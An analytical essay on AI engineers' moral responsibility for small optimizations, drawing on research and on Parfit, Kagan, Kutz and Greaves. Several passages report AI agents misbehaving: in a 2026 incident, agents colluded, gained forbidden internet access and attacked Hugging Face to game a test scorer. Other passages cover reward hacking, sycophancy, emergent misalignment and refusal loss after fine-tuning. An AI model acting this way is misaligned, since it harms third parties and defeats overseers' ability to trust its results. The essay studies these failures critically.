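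Few engineers would train a product on sabotage, so the insecure code experiment alone is weak evidence about routine work. But other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice and with examples of reward hacking, which are more relevant because a team can reward cheating without noticing it. The evidence has limits, though. Most of the datasets are at least partly synthetic, and when researchers used incorrect answers written by people, the misaligned models also tended to become incoherent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also find that the effect varies a lot from question to question.

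Filtering training data does not always stop unwanted traits from spreading from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could still become misaligned. Developers who train a model on another model's outputs, as in distillation, therefore can't always detect such problems by reading the data.

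### Side effects of fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One small Llama model originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples of everyday instructions, it began its answer with advice on planning the robbery.

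Training on general instructions weakened refusal in most cases, while training on math problems or medical exam questions mostly didn't. But math problems weakened it by 23 to 35 points in one model, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the result by as much as 26 points. An engineer therefore can't assume that harmless data will leave refusal intact, or that test results from an earlier version still apply.

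The fine-tuned models still had the information to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For each original model, Cao and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of a request, the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, even in a version that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. The fine-tuned versions differed from the originals just before the answer began, when their activity for harmful requests had become more like their activity for harmless ones. A probe can't show what information a model uses, but the result suggests that developers should repair the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

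Quantization can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even though the engineer only rounds the weights. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six small models. In ten versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary text stayed about the same or improved. In the worst case, refusals fell by 68 points while a quality score rose by 8, so a team that checked only quality would have concluded that this version was better than the original.

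Quantization does not always weaken refusal. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The 4-bit version of one model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The 4-bit version of another model was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer when the tester supplied the opening words. The third model showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions.

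Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size. On average, these had almost no effect on refusal, while reversing the real errors reversed the change. The exact pattern of rounding therefore matters, and the number of bits is a poor guide to safety. Both studies of quantization used small models and relied mostly on AI judges, so we can't infer from them how often compression weakens refusal in a frontier model. The risk for the volunteer in case D depends on whether the code only performs the same calculations faster, which should leave behavior almost unchanged, or also rounds the weights, which may change it more.

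### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI had given the agents a difficult cybersecurity test and intended them to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve.

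Many of those tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and then took part anyway, although some refused. Those that took part gained nothing by their own measure. Most already had an answer that would have passed but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

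It is harder to establish how far tuning caused this behavior. METR's investigation did not cover how it arose during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex forms of cheating became more common as the run went on. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and received a high reward. OpenAI says such rewards may have contributed to the later attack. The news site CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying that the company had trained the model for persistence and collaboration, among other things. Both traits are useful in an agent whose task has a solution.

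The incident was extreme, but METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

### Tuning that improves behavior

Tuning is also the main way to make a model behave well. The signal that had limited sycophancy at OpenAI was itself a reward that engineers had chosen and weighted. Improving such a signal is as much routine optimization as adding a thumbs-up score.

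Better proxies can also help social media users. When Milli and colleagues took the posts they had collected and ranked them by what people said they wanted to see, the feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But this was mostly because it showed fewer posts from the reader's political opponents, which might reinforce people's existing views. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile posts largely avoided this problem. In a separate experiment on the site, ranking hostile posts lower did not reduce likes and shares, so a better measure need not reduce engagement much.

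After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to expand its use of training rewards for agents that notice a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. An agent that can earn a reward by giving up on an impossible task has less reason to cheat. But the new rewards may create another proxy problem if agents learn to declare difficult tasks impossible.

### What developers could have foreseen

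Developers can usually foresee that a proxy will fail in some way but not exactly how. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and its published guidelines discouraged the behavior, but it had no test for it before launch. One simple test is to ask each factual question twice, once as a user who hopes the answer is yes and once as a user who hopes it is no, and count how often the model's answer changes.

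Damage from fine-tuning and quantization is easier still to catch. A developer can give the old and new versions the same harmful requests and compare the refusals. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues could already see much of the internal change after 25 of 200 training steps. Kadadekar designed a quick screen based on how a model words its refusals. It flagged all ten dangerous versions for full testing and cleared about two-thirds of the rest, but he tuned it on these models, so it may do worse on others.

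Refusal tests would not have caught emergent misalignment, because Betley and colleagues found that their models usually still refused openly harmful requests while giving hostile answers to innocent questions. Stopping the training early was not a simple fix either. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, which might eventually give developers some warning. For now, developers would have to test a wide range of unrelated questions after a narrow change, which few engineers would think to do for a coding model.

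*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this activity was. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack and now knows what to look for.

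An individual engineer is often less able than the organization to foresee a problem. Whoever added the thumbs signal to GPT-4o could have tested it carefully and found only benefits, because the trouble seems to have come from several changes acting together. The people who combined those changes and approved the launch were in a better position to find it, and they had also heard the expert testers' doubts.

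### From misbehavior to catastrophe

None of these failures was catastrophic. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update in less than a week, and the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts this but argues that a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet, and he cites the incident as a reason for pacing. One of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

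Trying to pass a test was enough to make hundreds of the agents attack a company that had nothing to do with it, so the argument does not depend on malice. Developers also cannot assume that smarter models will avoid such behavior. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, but it appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and 50% from the more recent GPT-4.1.

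There are also reasons for doubt. OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards, and it later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the same test. The models with emergent misalignment gave bad answers on many subjects but did not pursue any consistent goal, and saying that AI should enslave humans is very different from trying to make it happen. Amodei's timeline is a forecast that no experiment has tested.

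In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports some executives' reply that stronger models follow users' intentions better most of the time, along with the concession that the consequences can be worse when such models do go wrong. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as high. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

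The team in case C can ignore this dispute, because the GPT-4o update is enough reason to measure accuracy as well as ratings. The dispute matters much more to an engineer who designs rewards for powerful agents at a frontier lab. If those rewards teach agents to cheat, every improvement in the agents' abilities increases the danger, including improvements made by other people.

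## Whether one person's contribution makes a moral difference

An engineer can accept that AI progress is dangerous and still think that her own part in it doesn't matter. The usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. My improvement is tiny compared with the progress of the whole field.
2. If I did not make it, someone else would.
3. So making it carries no moral weight.

One person's improvement to an AI system is often small, and someone else would often have made it anyway. But a contribution's small size means it makes no moral difference only if tiny effects count for nothing, and the availability of a replacement means this only if people are responsible solely for the difference they make.

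Matuschak (2023), a designer of experimental software interfaces, describes a blunt version of this argument in *Ethics of AI-based invention*. He was wondering whether it would be wrong to build a reading tool on a language model. One person told him, a little sheepishly, "you're just not that important", arguing that the field was already moving so quickly that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but he did not think it settled whether he should build the tool.

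### Small contributions and thresholds

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the idea that tiny effects count for nothing. He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference that any single turn makes, but the thousand turns together take him from mild pain to severe pain. Parfit then changed the arrangement so that each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects did not count, these "harmless torturers" would be doing nothing wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of effects that nobody notices, or because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

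Small gains from routine optimization add up in the same way. No user would notice a 1% saving in pretraining compute, yet about 180 such savings compound to the sixfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI estimates. But everyone in Parfit's example knows that the total effect is bad. The example shows that people can't excuse contributing to a harm because their part is small, but it doesn't establish whether faster AI progress is a harm.

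Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) offers a way to measure a small contribution. Suppose a butcher buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect how many he orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if every purchase killed one chicken. Similarly, if the ability to break into a hospital's network appears at some level of effective compute, most 1% savings will not decide whether a model has that ability, but one of them will bring it to that level.

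In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains have buffers. A shop may throw away some of its meat every week, and its suppliers may ignore small changes in its orders. If a customer has good reason to think sales are far from the point where anyone would react, her chance of triggering an order is much lower than 1 in 25, and her expected effect is much smaller than the average effect.

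A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose about 10,000 people contribute to something that becomes harmful once the number of contributions reaches a threshold T. The average share is one ten-thousandth of the harm. The expected effect of one more contribution is the whole harm multiplied by the probability that the others' total is exactly one short of T. If that total follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability is about

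P = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−(T − μ)² / (2σ²))

If σ is 100 and the threshold is right at the expected total, P is about 1 in 250, so a contribution's expected effect is 40 times the average. If the threshold is 500 contributions away, P is about 1 in 67 million, and the expected effect is less than a six-thousandth of the average. Kagan's averaging is reasonable for someone who has no idea where the threshold is. Budolfson is right about someone who knows that it is far away, but by the same calculation, a person close to a threshold can matter much more than average.

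AI development has buffers too. If a lab has set its release date months ahead or is waiting for a new data center, an engineer who shortens a training run by half a day doesn't bring the release forward. But labs rarely throw away compute the way a shop throws away meat, so the saving is likely to produce a slightly stronger model instead of an earlier one. This makes Budolfson's objection weaker in case B, the 1% pretraining saving at a frontier lab, than it is for meat. The objection is much stronger in case A, because the hospital scheduling model is so far from the frontier that the buffers absorb practically any effect on frontier development.

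Julia Nefsky thinks the debate about odds rests on a mistake. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The act must be able to play a part in causing the outcome, and at the time of the act, it must still be possible that the outcome won't happen, at least partly because too few people act that way. Suppose a village needs roughly a thousand buckets of water to get through a drought, and one bucket more or less would make no difference to anyone. Each person who brings a bucket helps as long as the village might still run short, but not once there is plenty of water.

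Nefsky writes mainly about helping, but the same test can apply to harm. How it applies to AI depends on the outcome in question. If powerful AI will arrive eventually however few people work on efficiency, a single gain does not help to bring about its arrival. But a lack of efficiency gains could well delay powerful AI until someone knows how to control it, so by Nefsky's test each gain may help to make it arrive before then.

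An engineer can't tell from this account how strong a reason it gives her. To compare a possible contribution to disaster with cheaper software for hospitals, she needs at least a rough idea of the size of each.

### How many days of progress a gain is worth

One way to measure a gain is by how long the field would otherwise have taken to make the same amount of progress. If progress multiplies efficiency by r each year, efficiency grows by a factor of r^t in t years. A gain of g multiplies it by 1 + g at once. Setting r^t equal to 1 + g, solving for t and converting years to days gives

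days = 365 × ln(1 + g) / ln(r)

At r = 6, a 1% gain represents 365 × 0.00995 / 1.792, or about two days. A 5% gain represents ten days and a 20% gain about 37. A given gain represents less time when the field moves faster, so 1% is 3.3 days at r = 3 but less than one day at r = 60. The formula also avoids double counting, because the days from all the gains in a year add up to 365.

Two days is too high an estimate for most real gains, partly because labs also improve their models by using more chips. If training compute triples each year while efficiency rises sixfold, effective compute grows 18-fold, and a 1% gain is worth only 1.3 days.

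The formula also assumes that everyone gets the gain at once, whereas the engineer in case B works for a single lab. Suppose four equally strong labs take turns in the lead. She then has a one in four chance of being at the leading lab and moving the frontier forward by 1.3 days. Otherwise she only helps a follower catch up. Her expected effect on the frontier is about 7.5 hours, ignoring any pressure that a stronger follower puts on the leader.

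Now suppose that someone else would have found the same change three weeks later. After those three weeks, efficiency is where it would have been anyway, so the only lasting effect comes from what the lab did in the meantime with 1% more effective compute. If all the extra compute went into research, and research sped up in proportion, the lab would have gained 1% of 21 days, or about five hours. The lab has a one in four chance of being in the lead, so the expected lasting effect on the frontier is at most about 75 minutes.

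| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Expected advance from a 1% gain |
|---|---|
| Efficiency rises sixfold a year and everyone gets the gain | 2.0 days |
| Training compute also triples each year | 1.3 days |
| Only one of four equal labs uses the gain | 7.5 hours |
| Someone else would have found it three weeks later | 75 minutes at most |

The formula treats a gain as a single jump, but the gain can matter more than that because more efficient experiments also speed up later research. If research sped up in proportion to the gain, a 1% gain that nobody else would have found would add another 3.7 days of progress every year, which is more than the jump itself. The real figure is lower, because research also depends on people's time and good data, and because someone else would usually find the gain within a year.

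Even 75 minutes can matter if enough depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a million fewer people would die if powerful AI arrived a year later. If deaths scale with time, a gain that brings it 7.5 hours sooner would lead to about 860 more deaths, and one that brings it 75 minutes sooner would lead to about 140. If a year's delay would instead lead to a million more deaths, the same gains would prevent those numbers of deaths. People disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth, and perhaps neither is. But very few engineers will ever do anything else at work that could affect 140 lives, so the gain's small size is a poor reason to ignore it.

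These numbers depend on the assumption that harm is proportional to time. They also apply only to work that advances the frontier, not to case C, where a more flattering assistant can do harm from the day of release.

### When someone else would do it anyway

An engineer is easiest to replace when many people are looking for the same improvement. Teams at different labs read the same papers, run into the same bottlenecks and try similar remedies. AI agents make this overlap more common, since an agent that writes and tests kernels may find the same change no matter which engineer runs it.

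Leaving a job is a little different from holding back one change. Suppose an engineer finds four 1% savings a year, and her replacement would find three. By leaving, she prevents one saving a year, plus whatever the lab loses while the position is empty. Her replacement also leaves other work behind. If that work was at a rival lab, the rival also loses something, but if it was in medicine, the loss may fall on patients.

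This reasoning fails when the skill is scarce. If only a few people can keep a very large training run from breaking down, a lab may take a long time to replace one of them, and the replacement may be much worse. Ideas can also be hard to replace. Labs try to keep certain methods secret, which would be pointless if every rival were about to discover them.

The argument that one person's contribution makes no difference also fails when other people copy that person. Matuschak gave this answer to the claim that he wasn't important. Young designers look up to him, and he could imagine one of his projects leading some of them into careers in AI. He depends on imitators to turn his research into products, but he can't expect a startup that copies his designs to adopt his ethics. Successful imitators attract investors, and he thinks the effect of venture capital is almost purely to accelerate AI.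 His indirect effects could therefore be much larger than those of the reading tool.

Matuschak decided to avoid hype, to stop praising exciting AI papers on social media, and to share AI projects in progress only once he was confident of their benefits. These restrictions make it harder for him to develop his ideas, which he does partly through public conversation. Most engineers have fewer admirers, but the volunteer in case D is in a similar position, because anyone can copy and build on open serving code and the volunteer can't withdraw it later.

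He also asked what would happen if everybody followed the same rule. The first rule he considered permits inventing AI interfaces as long as the area seems low-risk and the idea seems highly beneficial. If everyone followed it, he thought, AI would probably destroy jobs at an unprecedented rate. But a rule against ever inventing a tool that displaces jobs would have ruled out the steam engine and the personal computer. A compromise would allow only inventions that displace jobs no faster than retraining and welfare programs can handle, but he admits that nobody could apply it without being able to see the future.

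The test helps expose exceptions that people make only for themselves, but its results depend heavily on how one words the rule. For example, if everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food, but that doesn't make it wrong to become a dentist. The test also assumes that everyone makes the same choice, while an engineer controls only her own. Matuschak kept working on his reading tool, with many caveats, but decided not to work on self-driving cars for the time being. He disliked that conclusion because so many people die in car accidents.

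### The Coxon resignation and the employees' letter

Jacob Coxon, a researcher much closer to case B than Matuschak, decided to stop in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on X, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He kept his shares in OpenAI. In one sense he looks easy to replace. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company went public that month, and there is no public sign that losing one pretraining researcher slowed it down.

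But his announcement received more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In November, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. The company could hire someone else to do his research, but a new hire could not have given that warning.

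But a person thinking of resigning can't count on such attention. Nolan points out that several researchers have left AI labs with similar warnings in recent years. It is also hard to tell whether the attention changed any company's plans. The case does show that the value of the lost work may be only a small part of what someone changes by leaving, and an engineer who resigns quietly over a dangerous project gives up most of the other effects.

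AI companies also use the replaceability argument to explain their conduct. On Coxon's account, people at Anthropic understand the dangers but think that no rival would be as responsible, so their company should develop the technology first. Samuel Marks, of Anthropic's oversight team, named commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors as reasons companies keep building. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

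Suppose only two labs are racing to improve AI, and each correctly believes that if it stopped, the other would continue. They could end the race only by stopping together. Each lab can truthfully say that someone else would do the work anyway, but this is true partly because the other lab reasons the same way. This may explain why neither stops first, but it doesn't show that the race is acceptable, and it gives neither lab a reason to refuse an agreement to stop together.

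*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that more than 1,300 employees eventually signed, can be read as a response to this problem. It describes the same pressure on countries as on companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A joint agreement is easier to reach if each lab knows that the others would also prefer to slow down, and knows that the others know this about it. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the US government became involved.

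One signature among 1,300 is itself a tiny contribution, so someone who signed because small contributions can matter should not dismiss their own engineering work merely because it is small. They could defend treating the two differently on other grounds. Signing requires little sacrifice, while refusing to do one's job may end a career. Nefsky's test also gives different results for the two acts, since the letter could easily have failed for lack of signatures, but the race will probably not end for lack of a few engineers.

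### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit used a case like this to argue that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of each act separately. The two shooters together killed the man, and the fact that he would have died anyway does not excuse either of them.

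Shooting an innocent person is wrong whatever anyone else does, but making a calculation more efficient is not wrong in itself. If the only objection to a change is that it brings a danger closer, most of that objection disappears if the change doesn't actually do so. Replaceability is therefore a better defense in case B than for the shooters. In case C, a team that knowingly tunes an assistant to mislead its users wrongs those users directly, and it would be no defense that a competitor was about to do the same.

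Bernard Williams gave a harder example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will pursue the research more enthusiastically. The usual calculation of consequences favors taking the job. Williams did not think the calculation could settle the matter, because it treats George's deepest commitments as one more preference to add up, and would require him to act against them whenever somebody else's plans make that useful.

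Some people at AI labs make roughly the colleague's argument. One Anthropic employee who works on capabilities has defended staying because they think the work reduces the risk of human extinction overall, though they put the chance that this is a terrible mistake at about 25%. The same employee thinks capabilities work at other labs is probably quite bad for the world, so the defense depends on Anthropic being better than its rivals.

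If the employee has a 75% chance of being right, the work has positive expected value only if the benefit when they are right is more than a third of the harm when they are wrong. Both the benefit and the harm should include only what this person changes. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, both are close to zero, and the defense of the work fails along with the objection to it. An employee therefore can't easily claim both that their work at a safer lab does a lot of good and that they are too replaceable to do any harm.

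Critics dispute the claim that Anthropic is safer. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive to him, and that people could use it to justify pressing ahead. The assumption that the alternative is worse deserves particular suspicion, because people who benefit from it have little reason to check it.

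The engineer and blogger Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, rejects "if I refuse, someone worse will do it" as a rationalization that engineers also use for surveillance products and addictive algorithms. He tells anyone who claims to be changing a company from inside to "show me what you changed". This demand is reasonable, because an employee who has never delayed a launch, improved a test or objected to a decision has little evidence of being better than a replacement.

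But Antonin mostly questions people's motives, and a well-paid engineer with a selfish motive may still be right about who would replace her. His example is also weaker than he suggests. He writes that Coxon tried to bring about change from inside and that "the inside did not move", but Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months.

The employee who defended staying also argued that taking such a job is usually not a grave moral failing, because most people who take one do not believe they are doing harm. One critic compared them with someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, and who still owes its victims some help in putting things right. Another pointed out that most AI researchers had heard the warnings, some of which came from their own chief executives. The employee conceded that failing to take such arguments seriously could be negligent, but thought that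 most people in that position would do the same.

### Taking part in a joint wrong

Christopher Kutz goes further than Parfit in separating responsibility from making a difference. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that a person who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for the harm the group causes, "independently of the actual difference I make". His best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a significant difference to the firestorm. Kutz thinks each crew member was still accountable for the city's destruction, because each meant to do his part in a joint attack.

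On this view, the key factor is a participatory intention, an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. The engineer in case B clearly has one, because she saves compute to help her lab train a model. If training that model is wrong because it exposes other people to a serious danger without their consent, she takes part in the wrong, even if a colleague would have found the same saving the next day.

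One objection is that AI engineers intend to build something useful, not to cause a disaster, whereas the crews that bombed Dresden meant to destroy the city. Kutz's view can be extended to risks that a group knowingly imposes as a side effect, but this requires a separate argument that imposing the risk is wrong. If the lab's precautions are adequate, or the benefits justify the danger, the lab does nothing wrong by imposing the risk, so its engineers are not taking part in a wrong.

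It is also doubtful that the whole field counts as a group. People at one lab share a project, but competing labs are trying to beat one another. Kutz discusses pollution, which results from many people acting separately, and recognizes that such harms are harder for his account. His principle fits an engineer's responsibility for her own company's model better than her responsibility for the global pace of AI. The engineer in case A has no part in a frontier lab's project, even if her firm rents computers from the same cloud provider.

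John Gardner attacked the principle itself in *Complicity and Causality* (2007). He argued that accomplices, like the people they assist, are responsible for the difference they make, but that accomplices make it through another person's wrongdoing. Someone who drives a burglar to a house has helped by getting the burglar there, even if the burglar could have taken a bus. A supposed accomplice who contributes nothing seems to have nothing to answer for except having wanted to help. Gardner's view threatens case B less than it may seem to, because the engineer who found the saving did contribute it, even if others were available to find it.

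Another problem is that people participate to different degrees, which Kutz's principle doesn't measure. A frontier lab employs cooks and accountants as well as pretraining researchers, and all of them knowingly help the company do its work. It would be strange to hold the cook as responsible for the model as the person who designed its training. The natural way to distinguish them is by how much each contributes and how closely their tasks are connected to the danger. This makes causal contribution relevant again, though not necessarily whether someone else would have done the same.

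Critics also worry that concern about complicity is self-indulgent. If Coxon had left unnoticed and been replaced the next morning, the world would have been no safer, and the only change would have been that he was no longer involved. Someone who follows Williams could answer that people are entitled to care about what they spend their lives doing. That seems right, but it is a better argument that leaving is permissible than that staying is wrong.

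Employees can also respond to complicity without leaving. Those who signed the July statement and stayed still take part in what their companies do, and on Kutz's view they can't excuse themselves by pointing out that each is one among thousands. But being part of the group also gives them a chance to change what it does, for example by refusing to approve an inadequate safety test. If they never use that chance, it is hard to see how it could justify their staying.

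## When nobody knows whether faster progress is better or worse

A gain that brings powerful AI slightly closer may cause deaths if faster progress is dangerous, or save lives if it is beneficial. The engineer in case B, who found a way to save 1% of pretraining compute at a frontier lab, therefore needs to know whether her effect is good or bad as well as how large it is, and she may have no idea whether it is good or bad. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in her position can ignore the effect or has to make a best guess.

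### Lenman's objection and the reply from symmetry

James Lenman raised the general problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). If the consequences of an act matter, then all of them matter, including those many centuries away. Small acts can have large remote effects, partly because they change who is born. In Hilary Greaves's example in *Cluelessness* (2016), someone helps an old lady across the road. Both get home slightly later, and they hold up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost always means that a different sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different person is born. Everything that person does is a consequence of helping the old lady.

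Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. Lenman concluded that we foresee so few of the consequences of our acts that their total consequences can't guide us.

Greaves shows that the remote effects of an act probably don't cancel out. Suppose an act has n independent remote effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Their sum is zero on average, but its average distance from zero is about √(2n/π), which grows with n. With 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, and with a million it is about 800. So helping the old lady has almost certainly made the far future better or worse by much more than the help was worth to her.

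Greaves's own reply relies on expected value. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. If we give these two possibilities the same credence, they cancel out, and the difference in expected value between the two acts depends only on their foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

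Greaves's reply depends on some version of the principle of indifference, under which people should give possibilities equal credence when their evidence favors none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. Suppose someone knows only that a book's cover has a single color. If they divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", they should give red a credence of one half. If they list ten colors, they should give red one tenth. Greaves accepts that the general principle is false, but she thinks a restricted version holds when each story has an exact counterpart. She argues that without some such principle, doctors could not draw conclusions from medical trials either.

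Many engineering choices involve only simple cluelessness. If an engineer has to pick between two equally fast versions of a kernel, her choice will change the far future, but she has no reason to expect either version to change it for the better, so she can toss a coin.

### When the unknowns are not symmetrical

Greaves thinks a harder problem, complex cluelessness, arises when a choice between two acts meets three conditions:

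1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think that those of the second act would tend to be substantially better.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving a child's life is good for the child, but it also affects the size of the population, perhaps for generations. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving each side a credence of exactly one half.

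Case B meets all three conditions. Faster progress could bring medical treatments sooner, but it could also leave too little time to make AI safe, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. Case D, in which a volunteer releases faster serving code for open-weight models, also meets them. The code makes it harder for a few companies to control who can use AI, but it also helps people who want to use AI for crime.

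Case C does not meet them. The team that tunes its assistant on user ratings has good reason to expect more flattery and worse advice, and few benefits to weigh against those harms. The team could argue that higher ratings bring in revenue, some of which might pay for safety research, but it could earn that revenue without misleading anyone.

The hospital scheduling model in case A has almost no effect on frontier AI, so doubts about the pace of AI give its engineer no reason to hesitate. But if the model helps hospitals save lives, it affects the population just as bed nets do. Anyone who thinks complex cluelessness makes case B impossible to judge should therefore say the same about much of medicine.

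Greaves notes that complex cluelessness also affects decisions outside charity, such as whether a government should go to war or whether a person should give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much distress. She suggests that feeling paralyzed about charity may be as unreasonable as feeling paralyzed about caffeine, or that her three conditions don't capture what is troubling about charity.

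Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues instead that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. The distinction is hard to draw in engineering. The choice between two equally fast kernels looks symmetrical until someone points out that one of them runs only on one company's chips, which could affect which countries can train large models. Still, an engineer who learns this has gained some evidence. If she can't tell how much the chips matter, her choice has become complex, but she had no such reason for doubt before, when she was going to toss a coin.

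### Choosing with a range of credences

Some philosophers think a person with complex cluelessness should have a range of credences instead of a single one. The engineer in case B might have a range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the probability p that faster progress is good. Suppose using her 1% saving is worth 10 units if faster progress is good and −10 if it is bad, while withholding it is worth 0. The expected value of using it is then 20p − 10, which ranges from −6 to 6.

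Mogensen defends the maximality rule as plausible for such situations. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every credence in the range. Here, using the saving is better at 0.8 and worse at 0.2, so the engineer may use it or not.

This doesn't mean the two options are equally good. If they were, any small advantage would break the tie. But if the saving also brings a certain benefit of 1 unit, such as lower electricity bills, the range becomes −5 to 7 and the engineer may still do either. The rule would require her to use the saving only if the certain benefit exceeded 6 units. In case A, the benefit to hospitals is large compared with any effect on the pace of AI, so it can settle the choice, at least if the engineer sets aside the effects on population.

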